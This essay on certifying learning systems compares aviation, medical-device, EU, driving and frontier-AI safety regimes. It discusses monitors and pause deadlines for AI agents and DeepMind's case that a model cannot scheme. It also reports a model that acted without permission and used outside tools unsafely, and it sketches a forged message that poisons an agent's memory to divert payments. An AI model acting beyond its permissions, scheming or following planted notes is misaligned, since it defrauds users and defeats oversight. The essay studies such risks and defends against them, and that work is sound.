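Sudden damage is different because an update next month cannot help the crew. Freezing the example controller's gains removes the function it exists to perform, so a policy of approving only frozen systems means aircraft must do without that function. That policy may be right for now, given the mixed results of NASA's flight tests and the shortage of evidence about real damage. Regulators should still weigh the risk of false learning against the accidents that adaptation might prevent. The argument for assessing something stable does not settle that comparison, because a proven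 range of gains is also stable.

### Rules about characteristics and rules about change

Most of these regimes control how people develop and modify a system. Fewer of them state what must remain true while it learns.

| Regime | Learning in service | Characteristics of the system | Control of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Left to further research | None specific to learning | New assurance for each version of learned AI |
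| EASA guidance and proposal | Excluded | Performance, robustness and generalisation of the frozen model | Documented offline updates |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Outside its scope | None for systems that learn in service | Intended for the development of learned AI |
| FDA change plans | Possible within an authorised plan | Criteria that the manufacturer proposes for each device | Agreed retraining and testing procedure |
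| AI Act | Allowed | Accuracy, robustness and control of feedback loops | No new assessment for changes fixed in advance |
| Machinery Regulation | Allowed within limits | Defined task and space, and no hazardous learned changes | Limits that the manufacturer sets before sale |

None of these regimes explicitly requires a learning process to be stable or to converge. In aviation, that is partly because the older regulations already require an aircraft to be stable with any kind of controller, including an adaptive one. But aviation has no accepted rule on what learning is allowed to do to an aircraft that was stable when the regulator approved it.

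The Machinery Regulation has such a rule for robots and other machines. A similar rule for aircraft could require developers to fix the limits of learning before certification and to show that no value learned within those limits takes the aircraft outside its approved stability and handling limits. This would be close to the first of Wilkinson and colleagues' two safety requirements for their example controller. Regulators could adopt the rule without deciding whether the controller counts as AI, but they would still need a way to judge the developer's proof.

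## Whether the characteristics apply beyond flight control

A limit on learning works for the example flight controller because engineers can calculate what each permitted gain does to the aircraft. Nobody can do this calculation for many other adaptive systems. Wilkinson and colleagues wrote their five safety objectives for one flight controller and excluded systems that evolve by random mutation or rewrite their own code. They still expected their advice to apply more widely, and one aim of their study was to advise on adaptive systems in air traffic control.

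Almost any system has some property that could be called stability, so a stricter test is whether developers can measure that property, set a limit for it before the system enters service, and show that the system is safe as long as the property stays within the limit.

### Criteria for adaptive systems in general

A US National Research Council committee called for criteria such as stability, robustness and resilience for adaptive systems of all kinds in *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014). Resilience is the ability to keep working, or to recover, after part of the system fails. The committee worried that a disturbance in one part of the aviation network could make the whole network deteriorate suddenly. A list of characteristics written for a single aircraft does not cover this danger.

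The committee also wanted evaluators to judge adaptive systems by their responses to a representative set of conditions. Individual results might not be repeatable, but they should be consistently acceptable. This is workable for a flight controller, because engineers can list the speeds, weights and gusts it will meet. It is much harder for a program that reads emails, because nobody knows what a representative set of emails would contain.

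Alves, Bhatt and colleagues at Honeywell and SRI, including Rushby, studied cockpits in which software replaces one of the pilots. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), they found it difficult to set formal requirements for a learning module that keeps evolving. Better tools may not solve this, because developers use machine learning mainly where they cannot write the desired behaviour down as explicit logic, and such behaviour is also hard to state as a requirement.

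Alves and colleagues describe existing notions of safety for machine learning as loose and specific to each field. They also note that aviation currently relies on pilots to take over when an automated function fails. With fewer pilots, the automation has to handle more of its own failures.

### Three test cases

The following three systems (all invented) are progressively less like a flight controller.

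- A vision system watches for people on a taxiway and tells a vehicle when to brake. Every night, it labels the day's images itself and retrains on them.
- A traffic planner decides the order in which aircraft land at a busy airport. It learns by reinforcement, with penalties for delays and for aircraft that come too close together.
- A language-model agent orders a company's supplies. It reads messages, pays suppliers and stores notes for later use. Another version also updates its own weights.

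Developers have built monitors that would suit two of these systems. SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians, has a monitor that detects images unlike those in its training data. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes how Borg and colleagues connected this monitor to a safety case.

The AI company OpenAI sets deadlines for monitoring its own agents. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces, and other programs investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring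 also covers reinforcement learning, when the model's weights are changing.

An asterisk in the table marks a counterpart that comes from SMIRK or OpenAI's published practice. The other entries are inferences from how the three systems work.

| Safety objective | Vision system | Traffic planner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stability and convergence before service | Partly: miss rate on a fixed set of images after each retraining | Partly: length of the landing queue, and whether the reward settles | No: scores on sample tasks may not carry over to other tasks |
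| 2. Both during operation | Partly: alarm for unfamiliar images* | Yes: distances between aircraft and length of the queue | Partly: review of actions, with a deadline for pausing* |
| 3. Control only when appropriate | Yes: approved light and weather conditions | Yes: approved traffic levels and weather | Partly: limits on tools and network access* |
| 4. No harmful transients | Partly: share of answers that change with the new weights | Yes: number of aircraft that change places at once | Partly: gradual release, though some actions are irreversible |
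| 5. No learning from noise | Partly: learning only from labels that another sensor confirms | Partly: minimum amount of data before each update | No: no general measure of whether a stored note is true |

The characteristics apply best to the planner, even though reinforcement learning is hard to analyse. The planner's safety depends largely on distances and numbers of aircraft, which people can measure without understanding what it has learned. Resilience also has a counterpart, the time needed to clear a backlog, and a regulator could set a limit on it. If the runway closes for half an hour while 24 aircraft an hour are arriving, 12 will be waiting when it reopens. If the runway can then handle 30 an hour and aircraft keep arriving at the same rate, clearing the backlog will take two hours.

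### Learning without a reference model

The flight controller's reference model supplies the correct response at every moment, but the vision system has no source of correct answers in service. Suppose 100 of a day's images show a person and the system misses 20 of them. It labels those 20 images as empty and retrains on its own labels. The new version can match every label, which brings its measured error to zero, so a monitor that checked only for convergence would raise no alarm even though the system still misses one person in five.

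The monitor for unfamiliar images could also become less useful. After a month of snow, images of snow are no longer unfamiliar, even if the system has labelled many of them wrongly.

A laser scanner that detects 18 of the 20 missed people would correct most of the labels. The developers would then have to verify the scanner, which would include checking whether it fails in the same weather as the camera. They could also test every new version on images that people have labelled. However, to show with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than one person in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 images of people with no misses. If they reused the same images every night and kept only the versions that passed, they would gradually select for success on those images.

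### No agreed distance from unsafe behaviour

In flight control, a pitch gain of 1.8 has a margin of 0.2 below a limit of 2.0. Air traffic control has similar limits. For example, the minimum separation near many airports is 3 nautical miles, so a plan that keeps two aircraft 4 nautical miles apart has a margin of 1 nautical mile.

The agent has no comparable scale. Suppose it has stored 10,000 notes, and a forged message leads it to add one that lists a thief's bank account as a supplier's. Its memory has grown by 0.01 percent, but every payment meant for that supplier now goes to the thief. Engineers could apply the result of testing one pitch gain to nearby gains, but they cannot do the same with notes. A dead band doesn't help either, because the harmful note need not be large or unusual.

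Testing every combination is also impossible, because even 30 notes, each present or absent, allow more than a billion possible memories. The advantage of stored notes over changing weights is that a person can read them and delete a false one. This makes an agent that learns only through notes easier to investigate and repair, though not necessarily easier to predict.

### No simple fallback action

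The taxiing vehicle can usually brake. The planner cannot stop aircraft in the air, but it can return to a fixed landing order while the aircraft circle. If each has enough spare fuel to wait 30 minutes and one can land every two minutes, this fallback works for up to 15 waiting aircraft. As in the Simplex arrangement, the system would have to switch early, before the queue reached 15.

Air traffic controllers could take over instead, but the National Research Council's committee warned that people come to rely on automation and lose the skills they need to replace it. They may also hesitate to intervene even when it is clearly faulty. Controllers therefore need to practice taking over regularly.

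Pausing the agent stops further actions but does not recover money it has already sent. Under OpenAI's deadlines, up to an hour could pass between a suspicious act and a pause. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time. Those deadlines may suit a training run inside a sealed environment, but an agent with access to a company's bank account would also need a limit on each payment.

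### Goals that do not fit into an error signal

The flight controller acts to reduce one number, its tracking error. The planner's reward is also one number, but it combines goals that should not be traded against each other. Suppose each minute of delay subtracts one point from the reward and each loss of separation between aircraft subtracts 1,000. If closer spacing saves 20 minutes of delay an hour, it increases the reward as long as the risk of losing separation is below 2 percent an hour. A planner that has learned perfectly could therefore space aircraft closely enough to cause about one loss of separation every 50 hours.

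A penalty of 20 billion points would reduce the acceptable risk to one in a billion per hour. But the planner would almost never encounter the penalized event, so it could hardly learn to avoid it. A better solution is a separate program that rejects any plan with too little separation. Its developers can verify this rule without knowing what the planner has learned.

The planner could still mistake random variation in delays for an effect of its strategy. If the average delay varies from day to day with a standard deviation of five minutes, the planner needs about 392 days under each of two strategies for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-minute difference at the 5 percent significance level. If it changed its strategy every day, it would mostly be responding to random variation.

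For the agent, even defining the error is hard. A user who asks it to "sort out the late delivery" may or may not want it to cancel the order. OpenAI met a problem of this kind with GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it cancelled in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that the model pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests could show that the model did worse than its predecessor, which is useful for deciding on a release but does not give the agent a correct answer to learn from in each new situation.

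### Updating the safety case as the system learns

Recent research on systems that keep changing focuses more on keeping the evidence current than on finding a new kind of stability. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a safety case show what each claim depends on instead of presenting safety as a single yes-or-no property. Developers could then tell which claims a change affects.

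*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method for handling updates and alerts that persist in operation. It identifies the affected parts of the assurance case and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. Other researchers have connected the tools that retrain and deploy models to the certification process, so that a monitor can trigger a new safety evaluation.

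Suppose the vision system's safety case has 12 pieces of evidence. Nine concern the brakes, the scanner and the vehicle's top speed, and three depend on the learned weights. After each nightly retraining, the developers need to renew only those three. But if renewing each one takes ten hours on the same test equipment, the developers need 30 hours per update, and a new update arrives every 24 hours. They would have to retrain less often, automate the tests, or restrict the vehicle so that fewer claims depended on the weights.

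This approach works only if the developers recorded the dependencies correctly. If they forgot a link between the camera and the brakes, the case would still contain evidence that was no longer valid.

### Automated driving

Outside aviation, automated driving comes closest to showing how regulators can assess a whole learned system. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and has been in its third edition since 2023. Developers who follow it write a safety case and must justify their evidence, but the standard doesn't set a required number of test miles. They also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case, and keep checking them once the product is in service. For a claim that the car detects cyclists in the rain, for example, an indicator could count late detections.

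UN Regulation No. 157 is binding in the countries that apply it. It took effect in January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. An amendment that took effect in 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 kilometres per hour. The system may operate only in specified conditions, and it must bring the car to a stop if the driver ignores a request to take over. The UN forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation. The draft combined a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring in service.

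Regulation 157 also shows that regulators can agree on a distance from unsafe behaviour. Under its original text, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the movement is visible for long enough and the time to collision is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. The formula allows for a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres.

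The vision system on the taxiway could use a similar formula, regardless of its weights. A car that retrained itself every night would be harder to approve, because its safety case would have to cover software versions that did not yet exist. Operating limits, a physical measure of danger and the ability to stop safely make assessment easier, but they do not replace evidence about the learning process.

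### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

AI developers have borrowed the safety case and applied it to language models, whose uses are much harder to list than a car's. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of possible arguments. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible, but wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and its researchers have since written templates for particular arguments, such as the argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills.

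*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) treats the safety case as a continuing process because people may discover new ways around a model's safeguards. The case can therefore become outdated even if the model learns nothing.

Google DeepMind wrote a full argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers do not intend. The argument has two premises:

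The first premise is that the model can cause severe harm by scheming only if it is at least as stealthy as the best humans and adequately understands its own situation.

Premise 2: The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

Conclusion: The model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers. They could not tell whether "the model" in the safety case included long-term memory and tools, or which Google employees would use it. DeepMind also had not defined "severe harm" in the case. If an agent stores notes, the case covers what the agent learns only if "the model" includes its memory.

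The reviewers also challenged the first premise with two accidents that caused harm without stealth. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and lost over 460 million dollars, which is below the reviewers' own threshold of a billion dollars for severe harm. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, fits their definition better. Both accidents show how quickly a privileged program can do damage, and Knight Capital's losses would have been complete within the hour that OpenAI's deadlines allow.

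The reviewers also wanted the case to state how long it was valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind's case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, but some of these make a model more useful, so its developers are likely to work on improving them. Aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, do not usually pursue changes that would invalidate the assumptions of their stability proofs.

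In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult.

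Several controls in the guidelines have close counterparts in the five objectives. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's outputs, for instance to train another model. Tracing these outputs resembles deleting a false note, except that the false lesson may already have reached other systems.

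The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. By November, OpenAI also had safety reviews before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to the public, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company trains frontier models without live internet access because it cannot yet fully rely on them to act as people intend.

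Outside assessors will examine some of the claims. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will check whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are specific enough to investigate, but the findings will apply only to the models Apollo examines. An agent that continued to update its weights would need a new assessment.

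### Too early or already needed?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that he expects safety cases to have bad effects on how people reason. One such effect could be confirmation bias, and the absence of accepted measures makes this worse because a reader cannot easily show that the argument is wrong. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found that AI companies' numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk lacked rigorous justification. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list but doubts that meeting all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

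Feakins and colleagues agree that current AI safety cases are weak, but they want to improve the method rather than abandon it. They criticise developers for assembling an argument after training, because a safety case should influence decisions from the start. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions that made a crash unlikely, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that AI developers lack established standards from which to derive safety requirements, a serious gap that they want to close with proper hazard analysis and new standards.

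David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, argues for urgency in an essay of 3 October 2026 explaining why he left the company. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI laboratories to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* adds that he does not believe current tests can guarantee safe behaviour after deployment. His argument supports safeguards around the whole system more directly than it supports writing safety cases.

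Both sides are partly right, because they have different claims in mind. No one can yet argue convincingly that a learning agent will never try to do something harmful, but engineers can already argue that the ordering agent can pay no more than 5,000 euros a day, and only to accounts a person has approved. Ordinary software outside the agent can enforce both limits, and engineers can verify that software regardless of what the agent has learned. The forged note about a bank account would then have no effect unless a person also approved the account.
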